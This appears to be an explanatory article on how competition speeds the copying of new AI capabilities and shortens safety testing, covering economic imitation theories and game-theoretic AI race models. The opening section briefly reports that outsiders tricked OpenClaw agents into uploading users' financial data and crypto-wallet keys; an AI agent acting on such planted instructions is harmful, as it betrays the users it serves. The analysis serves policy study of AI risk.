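# Premature spread of new AI capabilities through competing deployments

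## What premature spread of an AI capability means

An AI capability spreads prematurely when competing suppliers offer it to the public before testing it for as long as its risks warrant. OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its user's computer, shows how quickly competitors can copy a capability. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) reports that by mid-March 2026 Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu had all adopted it or launched a spin-off, within weeks. By then outsiders had tricked OpenClaw agents into uploading financial data and the keys to crypto wallets.

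The worry is that this kind of rivalry leaves too little time to find out what can go wrong. But speed alone doesn't show that there was too little time. Calling a release premature requires a standard that doesn't depend on how the release turned out.

### Terms

A demonstration is the first public showing that an AI system can do a given thing. Product launches, research papers and limited previews all count, since each shows rivals that the thing is possible. A competing deployment is a rival's own product offering the same capability. It may reuse the original's code, as several of the OpenClaw spin-offs do. Deployment has its ordinary meaning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as putting a system into operational use, where real users can reach it.

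Diffusion is the spread of a capability among those who supply it or those who use it, and it can spread more in one group than in the other. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports that Chinese suppliers took up OpenClaw almost at once, while many non-technical users gave up on it in less than a month because running a local agent took too much time, skill and money. The usual measure of spread among suppliers is the capability lag, the time between one developer first reaching a level of capability and a rival reaching it.

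Two practices can shorten that lag. The first is publishing a model's trained parameters (its "weights") so that anyone can download and run it. A rival can then build on this open-weight model without training one from scratch, though some of these models need more hardware than most small organisations have. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it recommended at least 64 specialised AI chips to run it. The second practice is distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires only access to the stronger model's answers. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, including Moonshot, of distilling its Claude model.

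The assessment window is the time before release in which a system can be tested for risks. It runs from the first version worth testing to launch day. The amount of testing done in a three-week window can vary widely, depending on how many people work on it and how much earlier testing they can reuse. Some testers may belong to an external evaluator, a body outside the developer that looks for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute. The developer then usually publishes a system card, its own report on the model's tests and safeguards. Some developers publish a similar document called a model card. A developer that wants more time can choose a restricted release, giving the model only to selected users before general release or instead of it.

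### When one more week is worth taking

Suppose a model is ready to launch and its developer could spend one more week testing it. Call the expected harm that the week would prevent *H*, and the benefit that people lose by waiting *B*. From society's point of view the week is worth taking if

*H* > *B*

and a release is premature if the developer goes ahead while this still holds. Everything turns on what one could reasonably expect on the day. A release that caused no harm may have been premature and lucky, and one that ended badly may have been a fair decision on what people then knew.

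*H* is the product of three factors that one can at least try to estimate: the chance that another week of testing turns up a previously unknown serious fault, the chance that the developer then fixes the fault or holds the model back, and the damage the fault would have done before someone noticed it in use. If those are 2%, one half and $100 million, *H* is $1 million. (All the dollar figures in this example are invented.) Each factor can be close to zero. However good the testers are, the extra week prevents no damage if the developer would launch regardless of what they found.

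Judging a delay week by week is misleading when a test yields nothing until it is finished. A six-week study will look like a waste in each of its first five weeks, so the comparison should be between what the full study yields and everything lost by waiting for it.

The firm does a different sum. In Commey's model a private laboratory maximises its profit minus the share of the harm that it bears itself, while a social planner counts all the benefits and all the harms, including the lasting cost of publishing weights that nobody can recall. Commey uses this to compare ways of releasing a model rather than lengths of testing, but the accounting carries over. If *s* is the firm's share of the harm and *L* the profit it expects to lose by waiting, the firm takes the extra week only if

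*s* × *H* > *L*

The firm now counts only part of the harm, because much of it falls on strangers it will never have to compensate. *L* has also replaced *B*, and this change matters at least as much when the firm has rivals.

Suppose a million customers would each pay the firm $2 a week for a product worth $3 a week to them. A rival sells a slightly worse version, worth $2.80, at the same price, and serving a customer costs either firm nothing. If the first firm waits a week to launch, its customers go to the rival. The firm loses $2 million, and would lose more if some of them never came back. The customers lose 20 cents each, or $200,000 in all. The rival gains the $2 million, so for society the lost business is mostly a transfer between companies. If *H* is $1 million, society should prefer that the firm wait, because the harm avoided is greater than the customers' $200,000 loss. But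 a firm that bears a tenth of the harm compares $100,000 with the $2 million it would lose by waiting, so it launches.

Making the firm pay for all the harm it causes would not change its decision in this example, since $1 million is still less than $2 million. Full liability closes the gap between *s* × *H* and *H* but does not change the gap between *L* and *B*.

The example assumes that the rival's version is safe. If it has the same fault, customers who switch are exposed anyway, and the first firm's week of testing prevents almost nothing. The firm's release then adds little of what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the risk beyond what existing models already pose. A lone delay is close to pointless, and the sensible question is whether all the suppliers should wait. If they do, customers have no substitute and the week costs society the full $3 million, so waiting is worthwhile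 only if it prevents more than $3 million in harm. The spread as a whole can therefore be premature even if no single firm's release was premature given what its rivals were doing. *B* is small when one firm waits and large when they all do, so an argument for delay is invalid if it combines the small *B* from the first case with the large *H* from the second.

Firms can also wait too long. Suppose a firm has no rival and would bear all of the $2.5 million in expected harm from releasing now. Waiting a week costs it only $2 million in sales, so it waits. But the delay costs society $3 million in value, which is more than the harm it avoids. Commey finds that private and social rankings of release policies diverge in both directions. A laboratory that profits from keeping a model closed may restrict it more than is good for society, and one that gives a model away to undercut a competitor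 may restrict it too little.

Withholding a model delays only those who can't get a substitute. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant yearly rate λ, so the chance of still being without one after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). With the paper's baseline rates, 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, a year of withholding leaves about half the defenders without the capability but only 39% of the attackers. These rates are illustrative, not estimates, and Commey lists the real ones among the things nobody has measured. But a delay holds back casual misusers almost completely, because they have almost no other route to the capability.

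Because so much is unmeasured, the test often won't settle whether spread is premature. It will when one side clearly outweighs the other, such as when a developer skips a two-day check that caught a serious fault in its previous model. When two people disagree about a case, the test also shows which number they disagree about.

### Four links

People usually state the worry about competition in a single sentence. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, sorted 1,725 descriptions of AI risks from 74 documents into 24 kinds. The one they call "competitive dynamics" has developers and states racing to build and deploy AI for advantage, which raises the risk that they release unsafe and error-prone systems. That sentence packs together several causal claims, and for the spread of a newly demonstrated capability they come to four:

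1. A demonstration prompts rivals to copy it.
2. Rivalry makes them copy faster than they otherwise would.
3. Rivalry shortens the assessment of what they release.
4. The shorter assessment lets through harm that a longer one would have prevented.

Any of these can be false while the others are true.

The first condition fails when the rival would have built the capability anyway. Tencent's assistant QClaw grew out of the OpenClaw boom, but its more ambitious agent for WeChat had been in development since the year before, according to a company source whom Lu quotes in *Tencent unveils five OpenClaw agents in race to control AI interfaces*. If the two had launched in the same month, both would have looked like reactions to the boom.

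Fast copying may also have nothing to do with rivalry, because copying may simply take little work. QClaw took about two weeks to develop, and a company with no competitors might well spend two weeks on a popular product whose code is free. The second link needs evidence that the firm would have been slower if no other firm had been moving. There are reasons to expect this. A firm may act early to keep a rival from getting there first (pre-emption), or because it thinks early entrants keep a lasting edge (first-mover advantage). It may also copy because it takes other firms' choices as evidence or fears standing out (herding), which can happen without a race for customers.

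On the third link, developers have an incentive to shorten tests, because one that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, as Bengio and colleagues point out. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of such testing, adds that a developer who can guess when its rivals will launch faces a soft deadline of its own. Other incentives can work against this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, grants that competition can lead to earlier deployment and less evaluation but denies that it always makes systems less safe, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can alter the outcome. Some of the firms that followed OpenClaw did compete on reliability. Nvidia, Perplexity and the start-up Genspark were among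 those pitching "enterprise-ready" versions, and Genspark claimed that its own was safer than the original, as The Information reported. Genspark's claim is not a test result, but it suggests that a copy need not be more hazardous than the original.

The last link can fail in two ways. A short test may be enough, as when a product differs little from one that its maker has already examined at length. Or the harm may be one that longer testing would not have caught. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while scoring about as well as more reliable models on the standard benchmarks. Another month of those benchmarks would not have exposed the problem, but a different kind of test might have. Whether a harm counts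 as avoidable therefore depends on which tests people knew how to run at the time.

The whole argument requires all four links to hold, so it is less certain than any one of them. Someone who is 80% confident in each link, given the ones before it, should be about 41% confident in all four. A release can still be premature if one of the links fails. For example, a developer with no rivals in sight can launch too early out of carelessness or optimism. That release would be premature by the test above, but it would need a different remedy, since competition didn't cause it and an agreement among rivals wouldn't help.

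The evidence on these links comes in several kinds, and each kind reaches only part of the chain:

- Economic theory explains why a firm might copy early or prefer to wait, and leaves open how often AI developers are in either position.
- Game-theoretic models of races work out how much testing a developer would give up for speed, but only under the payoffs that the modeller has assumed.
- Experiments can isolate rivalry as the cause of haste by adding or removing a competitor, with the drawback that their participants are not AI companies.
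- Statistical studies of real firms get round that drawback, at the price of never being sure that rivalry was the only thing that differed between them.
- Records of how quickly rivals matched a capability measure the speed of copying, without separating rivalry from cheapness.
- From records of how long developers tested their models one can see whether assessment windows have shrunk, though not why, or what the missing weeks would have turned up.
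- Case reports give the order of events and sometimes a stated motive, and cannot say how typical either is.
- Earlier technologies have the advantage that the harm, if there was any, has had time to appear, and the disadvantage that they spread by other means and under other rules.
- Attempts to delay a release show what rivals did with the time, while what would have happened without the delay remains a guess.

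## Economic theories of why rivals copy a demonstrated capability

A firm might copy a capability that another firm has just demonstrated for at least four reasons. The demonstration may have convinced it that the capability works and that people want it. It may hope to reach some part of the market before another firm does. It may be copying because other firms are. Or copying may have become cheap. Real cases usually mix these reasons, but the distinction matters because an agreement among rivals could stop a rush to be first but not a fall in costs.

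### Removing doubt

Suppose a firm could spend $100 million trying to build a new AI capability and would earn $400 million if it succeeded. (The examples for all these theories use invented figures.) The project breaks even at a 25% chance of success. If the firm estimates the chance at 20%, the expected return is $80 million, so the project loses $20 million on average and the firm doesn't pursue it. If the firm estimates the chance at 90%, the expected return is $360 million and the project gains $260 million on average.

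That 20% may combine two separate doubts. The firm might see a 40% chance that it can build the product and a 50% chance that people will want it. A research paper showing how to build it might raise the 40% to 95%, which brings the overall chance of success to about 48%, enough to make the project worthwhile. A popular product also shows that there is demand, so it might raise both chances to 95% and the overall chance to about 90%.

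The copier may now have to share the market, however. Copying pays if

*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the profit if it succeeds and *C* the cost of trying. A competitor's demonstration raises *p* and lowers *V*. If *V* halves to $200 million, a copier with 90% odds still gains $80 million. If the first firm captures so much of the market that *V* falls below about $111 million, the copier should stay out, even though it no longer doubts the technology.

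Richard Jensen's 1982 model is the standard model of how doubt delays adoption. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe 2002) describes it in a survey of the field. In the model, a firm doesn't know whether a new technology will be profitable. It receives free but unreliable news, revises its estimate of the probability, and adopts once the estimate passes a threshold. The threshold is above the break-even probability because a firm that waits may learn something that saves it from a loss. Raising the estimate from 20% to 90% means raising the odds from 1:4 to 9:1, a factor of 36. If each piece of good news is twice as likely for a profitable technology as for an unprofitable one, five pieces in a row multiply the odds by 32 and raise the estimate to 89%. A working product that anyone can try may raise the estimate as much in an afternoon.

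If this is why firms copy, it shouldn't matter who demonstrated the capability. A demonstration by a university laboratory, or by a company that can't sell in the copier's market, should prompt at least as much copying as one by a direct competitor, since it doesn't change *V*. Firms that were already convinced shouldn't change their plans, and a second demonstration of the same capability should have little effect.

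### Pre-emption

Knowing that a technology works makes it worth adopting but doesn't explain why firms would hurry. Fudenberg and Tirole gave the classic explanation in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). They considered two identical firms that know a technology works and would pay less to adopt it later. Each firm sees immediately when the other adopts, and neither can commit in advance to an adoption date.

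Say each firm earns $10 million a year with its old technology. If one adopts, it earns $30 million a year and the other drops to $5 million. Once both have adopted, each earns $15 million. Adoption costs $200 million today, and the cost falls by about a third each year. Both firms discount future money at 10% a year. The reasoning starts from the second firm and works backwards:

1. Once its rival has adopted, the second firm gains $10 million a year by adopting too. It waits until the falling price and the interest on the money no longer save it that much, which happens after 5.8 years, when adoption costs $20 million.
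2. A firm that was certain of going first would gain $20 million a year by adopting, so it would move sooner, after 4.0 years and at a cost of $40 million. Valued today, its profits after that cost come to $123 million, against $112 million for the firm that follows.
3. But neither firm can be certain of going first. If one plans to adopt after 4.0 years, the other can take the $123 million position by moving slightly earlier, and then the first does better by moving earlier still.
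4. The undercutting stops only when going first is worth no more than going second. With these figures that is after 1.9 years, when adoption costs $94 million and each firm's position is worth $104 million.

The race halves the wait and leaves both firms poorer. They would avoid it if they could commit to adoption dates in advance. In Reinganum's earlier model, *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), they do commit, and with these figures they would adopt after 4.0 and 5.8 years.

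In this model, however, rivalry brings forward the demonstration without changing the date of the copy. The second firm adopts after 5.8 years whether the first adopted after 1.9 or 4.0. A firm that copies fast to pre-empt rivals must therefore be trying to be first at something else, such as selling in its own country or selling to businesses. That is easy to imagine when several firms could copy, but Fudenberg and Tirole warn that their result about equal profits doesn't extend to markets with more than two firms.

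Very fast copying can weaken the race to adopt. If the follower would respond almost immediately, going first brings little extra profit, and Fudenberg and Tirole show that both firms may then adopt late. A small doubt about the rival can also delay adoption. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, supposes that each firm thinks its rival might be a pure imitator, able to follow but never to lead. A firm that hasn't moved by the expected date then looks like an imitator, so its rival has less reason to hurry. Since looking like an imitator is useful, real innovators hold back too. Hendricks points to an experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey in which people played a similar turn-taking game. In theory the first player should have ended every game immediately, but this happened in only 37 of 662 games. A firm that has just demonstrated a capability has shown that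 it isn't a pure imitator, which gives its rivals more reason to rush the next one.

A lead can also discourage rivals from competing. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues find in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions an arbitrarily small head start makes competitors give up, unless a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. So a demonstration might prompt rivals to copy the capability or convince them that they have lost.

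Pre-emption should make firms accept higher costs to move sooner, and they should stop hurrying once the rival is gone. Hoppe cites a test by Genesove on American daily newspapers deciding in the 1960s whether to buy offset presses. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press. That fits the theory, though a town that has lost a newspaper may differ in other ways.

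### Following the crowd

A firm in a herd sees only that other firms have decided to go ahead, and it takes those decisions as evidence. This differs from learning from a demonstration, where the firm can see the result.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how this can go wrong even if everyone is rational. Firms decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 and costs ½. Each has done its own private research, which gives the right answer with some probability above one half (say 70%). Each sees what earlier firms decided but not what their research showed, and a firm that can't choose between the options tosses a coin. Suppose the private findings come out good, good, bad, bad, bad:

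| Firm | Its own research | Chance the thing is worth having, given all it can see | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 70% | Adopts |
| 2 | Good | 84% | Adopts |
| 3 | Bad | 57% | Adopts |
| 4 | Bad | 57% | Adopts |
| 5 | Bad | 57% | Adopts |

Firm 3 can tell that firm 1's research gave a good result. Firm 2 either got a good result too, or got a bad one and adopted on a coin toss. Together, their decisions to adopt outweigh firm 3's own bad result, so it adopts. Firm 4 knows that firm 3 would have adopted whatever its result, so it learns nothing from firm 3's decision and is in the same position as firm 3. Every later firm adopts too. If the first five firms had shared their results, three bad and two good, they would have put the chance that adopting was the right choice at 30% and decided against it.

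When each firm's research is 70% accurate, firms herd on the wrong choice about a quarter of the time. If the first firm's research is even slightly better than everyone else's, the second firm follows it, and the herd reflects only the first firm's research. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a single public report can be enough to break such a herd and make firms use their own judgement again, even if the report is less informative than one firm's own research. In their simulation with 75% accuracy, the thousandth decision-maker is in a herd on the correct choice 81% of the time without public reports, and 98% of the time with an average of ten reports along the way.

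Firms can also copy others without learning anything from them. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that when organisations don't understand a technology well, or aren't sure what they want from it, they model themselves on others that look successful or legitimate. Managers can also defend a failed decision more easily if everyone else was doing the same thing. These motives may help explain a pattern described in *Patterns in the Diffusion of Strategies across Organizations* (O'Neill and Buchholtz, 1998), in which a strategy spreads even though more adoptions fail than succeed. But uncertainty may not always lead to copying. *Reconceptualizing imitation* (2023), a review of management research, lists the idea that it does among the field's core assumptions and presents emerging counter-assumptions to it.

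*Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) divides theories of business imitation into two groups. In information-based theories, firms copy others that they think know more, while in rivalry-based theories they copy to keep up with competitors. This suggests that the two motives can be told apart by looking at whom a firm copies. A firm seeking information should copy respected firms, including those in other markets, whereas a firm acting out of rivalry should copy its closest competitors even if it thinks they are making a mistake.

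If firms are herding, copying should depend mostly on the number and standing of the firms that have already adopted the capability, and little on how well their products are doing. Modest bad news should also make many firms drop the idea at about the same time, whereas firms that copied because they had seen good results should be less easily deterred.

### Falling cost

In the first example, a project with a 20% chance of a $400 million payoff was worth $80 million, and the firm turned it down because it cost $100 million. If the cost drops to $70 million, the firm should go ahead even if nobody has demonstrated anything and it knows of no rival.

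Building an AI model mainly requires computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people, and a copier can save on each of them. A published method gives every rival the algorithm at once, while an engineer who changes jobs takes know-how to a single firm. Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's outputs, saves on data, though a restricted release may delay it. When a developer releases a model's weights, rivals avoid almost every cost except that of running the model. The price of computing falls regardless of what the leading developer does.

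*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) examines how cheaper computing affects the gap between leaders and followers. Better chips and more efficient algorithms drive the cost down, sometimes steeply. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

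Each gain in efficiency lets more developers afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also gives every developer more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The developer with the largest budget still reaches each level of performance first. Suppose a new capability takes $100 million of computing this year and the cost halves every year. A developer that always spends $100 million has the capability now, one that spends $25 million gets it in two years, and one that spends $1 million gets it in a little under seven. But after two years the largest spender can train a model that would have cost $400 million at the start, so it may already have found the next capability.

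In the example, budgets are fixed and every developer is equally efficient. Pilz and colleagues point out that the biggest developers have raised their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods to themselves, both of which widen the gap. The gap narrows when extra performance stops being useful, as with recognising handwritten digits. Not every important capability starts with the big spenders. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did. Publishing a model's weights also lets others use its capabilities without training a model of their own.

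If firms copy a capability because copying has become cheaper, those with larger budgets should copy it earlier. Copies should also cluster after whatever lowered the cost, such as a paper or a release of weights, even if the capability was demonstrated long before. Firms without competitors should copy it too. Some apparent copies may be independent, since developers who start from the same published research can reach the same result.

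### When waiting wins

A follower can let the leader make the mistakes and then enter with a better product, as Boeing did with the 707 after the British Comet airliner's accidents. Whether this beats going first depends on the odds of success, how much cheaper it is to follow, and how customers respond to the improvement.

Suppose the first firm to market earns $400 million if the capability works, the second earns $200 million, and each pays $100 million to build it. The second firm builds only after seeing the first succeed, so it never loses its investment. If the chance of success is 30%, going first is worth $20 million on average and following is worth $30 million. At 90%, going first is worth $260 million and following only $90 million. The two strategies are worth the same when the chance is one in three. Hoppe reports a similar threshold in her own model, where firms race to be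 first above it and wait for each other below it. Near the threshold, a slightly less promising technology can leave both firms better off, because they stop spending money on the race.

If copying costs only $40 million, waiting becomes the better choice at any odds below 42%. In *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023) model how the ratio of the leader's cost to the follower's affects when firms enter. When the leader pays no more than the follower, firms race once demand is high enough. When the leader pays much more, every firm would rather be second, and the market can stay empty long after someone should have entered. When the leader pays only somewhat more, firms may race at one level of demand and wait at a higher one.

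Now suppose the follower's product wins over some of the leader's customers, so that each firm earns $300 million. If copying still costs $40 million, waiting is more profitable even if success is certain, netting $260 million rather than $200 million. In *Better Late Than Early*, Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) describe a similar outcome, in which one firm enters early with a basic product and enjoys a temporary monopoly, while the other keeps developing and ends up earning more. They find that this requires customers who differ enough in how much they value quality. If the early product locks customers in, or if imitation is slow, firms again have reason to race to be first.

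Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube later studied a version of this model and found less advantage in waiting. In their version, if quality improves over time at no cost, the firms always race to be first, because a period as the only seller is worth more than having the better product. Being second pays only if improving the product requires heavy research spending. Frontier AI looks closer to that case, because each improvement is expensive.

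There is some evidence that followers do well. Hoppe cites a study by Golder and Tellis of 50 markets in which late entrants were more successful on average and almost half of the pioneers failed. Earlier research had overstated pioneers' success by leaving out the ones that disappeared. But in a study of 112 new industrial products in France, also cited by Hoppe, followers that entered sooner did better than those that waited longer.

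A short capability lag is compatible with a strong second-mover advantage. In Dutta and colleagues' model, the follower waits after the demonstration, so the copy arrives late and is visibly better. In Dai and colleagues' model, much of the waiting happens before the demonstration, and if following is cheap enough, the second firm enters as soon as the first has. Distillation and open weights make following cheaper, so they could discourage firms from going first while making the copies come faster.

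## Game-theoretic models of how rivalry shortens assessment

A firm that wants to reach the market sooner can spend more money or do less testing. The last section covered theories about spending, while game-theoretic models of AI races deal with testing. In these models, each competitor decides how much safety to give up for speed, knowing that its rivals face the same decision. Most of them concern a race to build one extremely powerful AI system, where the harm is a catastrophe that hits every competitor. The reasoning applies to ordinary product releases only where precautions delay the release.

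### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work starts from. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *q* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus *q*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's *q* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

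Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*:

1. If the leader chooses safety *q*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *q* − *d*.
2. Winning that way is worth about *q* − *d* to the second team, since that is the chance that its AI works.
3. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*) × *q*, because the leader's AI works with probability *q*.
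4. The second team therefore stays behind as long as *q* − *d* is no more than (1 − *e*) × *q*, which simplifies to *q* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, where *d* is its lead and *e* is the level of hostility, or full safety if *d* is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.2 (a fifth of the speed it would lose by taking full precautions) and hostility of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The leader still wins, but it takes fewer precautions because its rival is close behind.

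Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random from a range that starts at zero. A wider range means that capability counts for more and skimping on precautions for less. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Range of capability | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
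|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, risk is lowest when neither team knows where it stands. A small cut in safety then changes who wins only if the teams happen to be almost level, but it makes a team's AI more dangerous whenever that team would have won anyway. If both teams can see that they are level, the same small cut decides the race. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. People may behave similarly, since trailing players were more inclined to choose the unsafe option in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

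A demonstration can show rivals how far along a developer is. In this model, it could raise the risk even if it gave them nothing worth copying. It could also lower the risk by revealing a large lead, because a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution.

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With capabilities between 0 and 1 and hostility of 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 50% to 80% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 67% to 83% if every team knows all of them. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals.

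Sharing the prize works like reducing hostility. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the firms pledge half, and each thinks a donation is only 20% as bad as a disaster. Hostility of 0.5 then has the same effect as hostility of 0.28, and the leader in the example above raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.72. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous. In their design, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs.

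### Caution as a collective-action problem

Firms can take more risk than they would like even when they aren't hostile to one another. Customers, courts and regulators ordinarily give companies reasons to make safe products. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that all three incentives may be too weak for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and competition weakens the incentives further by rewarding speed. If the companies would all prefer to take less risk, they face a collective-action problem, in which each would be more careful if it could rely on the others to do the same.

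Suppose two firms each choose between testing fully and rushing. (The figures are invented.) They earn $10 million each if both test and $6 million each if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns $12 million and the other earns $4 million. Rushing earns a firm $2 million more whatever the other firm does, so both rush and earn $6 million each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't help, because a firm that is certain its rival will test still does better by rushing.

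Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: high trust, large shared gains from cooperating, large shared losses if nobody does, little to gain from cheating and little to lose from being cheated. Changing the numbers in the example shows how these conditions interact. If a firm that rushes alone earns only $9 million, cheating on a rival that tests no longer pays, and trust starts to matter. Each firm then prefers to test as long as it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. If the firm that tests alone also earns $5.5 million rather than $4 million, that threshold falls to one-third. And if two rushing firms would earn only $3 million each, testing is better whatever the rival does, so trust no longer matters.

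### Slowing down when rivals can respond

In the models so far, each firm chooses once, but real developers can change course when they see what a rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms run a continuous risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

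Say that a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. To keep things simple, let the risk be the same however far ahead of safety the leader gets. Two comparisons then settle what the firms do:

- If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety knowledge, profits grow by 5%. When the risk of disaster is below 5% a year, the extra growth is worth more than the risk, and the firms can't sustain restraint.
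- A leader that slows down alone, against a rival that races regardless, gives up half a year's progress every year, which costs it 10% in profits. When the risk is above 10% a year, it slows down anyway.

Between 5% and 10%, the outcomes where both firms hold back and where both race are stable. The firms would be better off if both held back, but each races if it expects the other to race. This matches the version of the two-firm example in which a firm tests if it trusts its rival enough.

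Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can't see each other's unreleased models, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for how long the delay between building and deploying a model can be before mutual restraint breaks down. With the figures above and future profits discounted at 15% a year, the longest delay is about one year if the risk is 5.5% and about eight years if the risk is 8%. So the delay matters most when the case for restraint is already weak.

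This complicates the case for longer testing, because the time a developer spends testing a model privately is part of the delay. As a remedy, Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an external evaluator work inside the company and report on its unreleased models. Rivals could then learn about a model's capabilities during testing.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, models firms that can only stop for good. A firm that sees its rival stop has less reason to continue. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point at which a firm would not continue even if its rival had stopped. If news of a stop travels slowly, racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium. Faster news can also do harm, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. If the firms trust each other only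 moderately, greater transparency can therefore first destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, then restore it once news travels fast enough.

These results differ from those in the table above, where ignorance was safest, because here firms can respond to each other. Knowing a rival's progress lets a firm make its restraint depend on the other's. The teams in the table choose their level of safety only once, so they can use the same knowledge only to work out how small a cut in safety would win.

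### Three laboratories and a common rule

The models above show the direction of rivalry's effect, but not its size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and slowing down together. In its model, three laboratories go through a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable, while 5% always goes to safety research. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but also prolongs exposure to AI that is already dangerous.

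The three racing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe before then. A common rule with the best combined outcome for all three would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

Gan attributes the gap to competition and a shared hazard. A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories ruins them all, so each counts only a third of the danger that its own research adds. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard by at least a minimum amount, the "hurdle". Each laboratory values arriving a month sooner at 0.25% because it discounts the future, and at another 2.5% because it is more likely to win the prize. Since it counts only a third of the hazard, the hurdle is three times the sum, or 8.25%. Under the common rule,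 the hurdle is only 0.25%.

| Forces at work | Hurdle | Computing spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared hazard | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival times to the 3.1%.)

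The contest's share of the gap depends on which force one removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points, or 91%. If one first removes the shared hazard, by making each laboratory count all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The order matters because the forces multiply. When a laboratory counts only a third of the hazard, every private gain, including the prize, has three times as much weight relative to the hazard, so removing the shared hazard also weakens the contest. Gan reports the average of the two orders, 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the shared hazard becomes the larger force.

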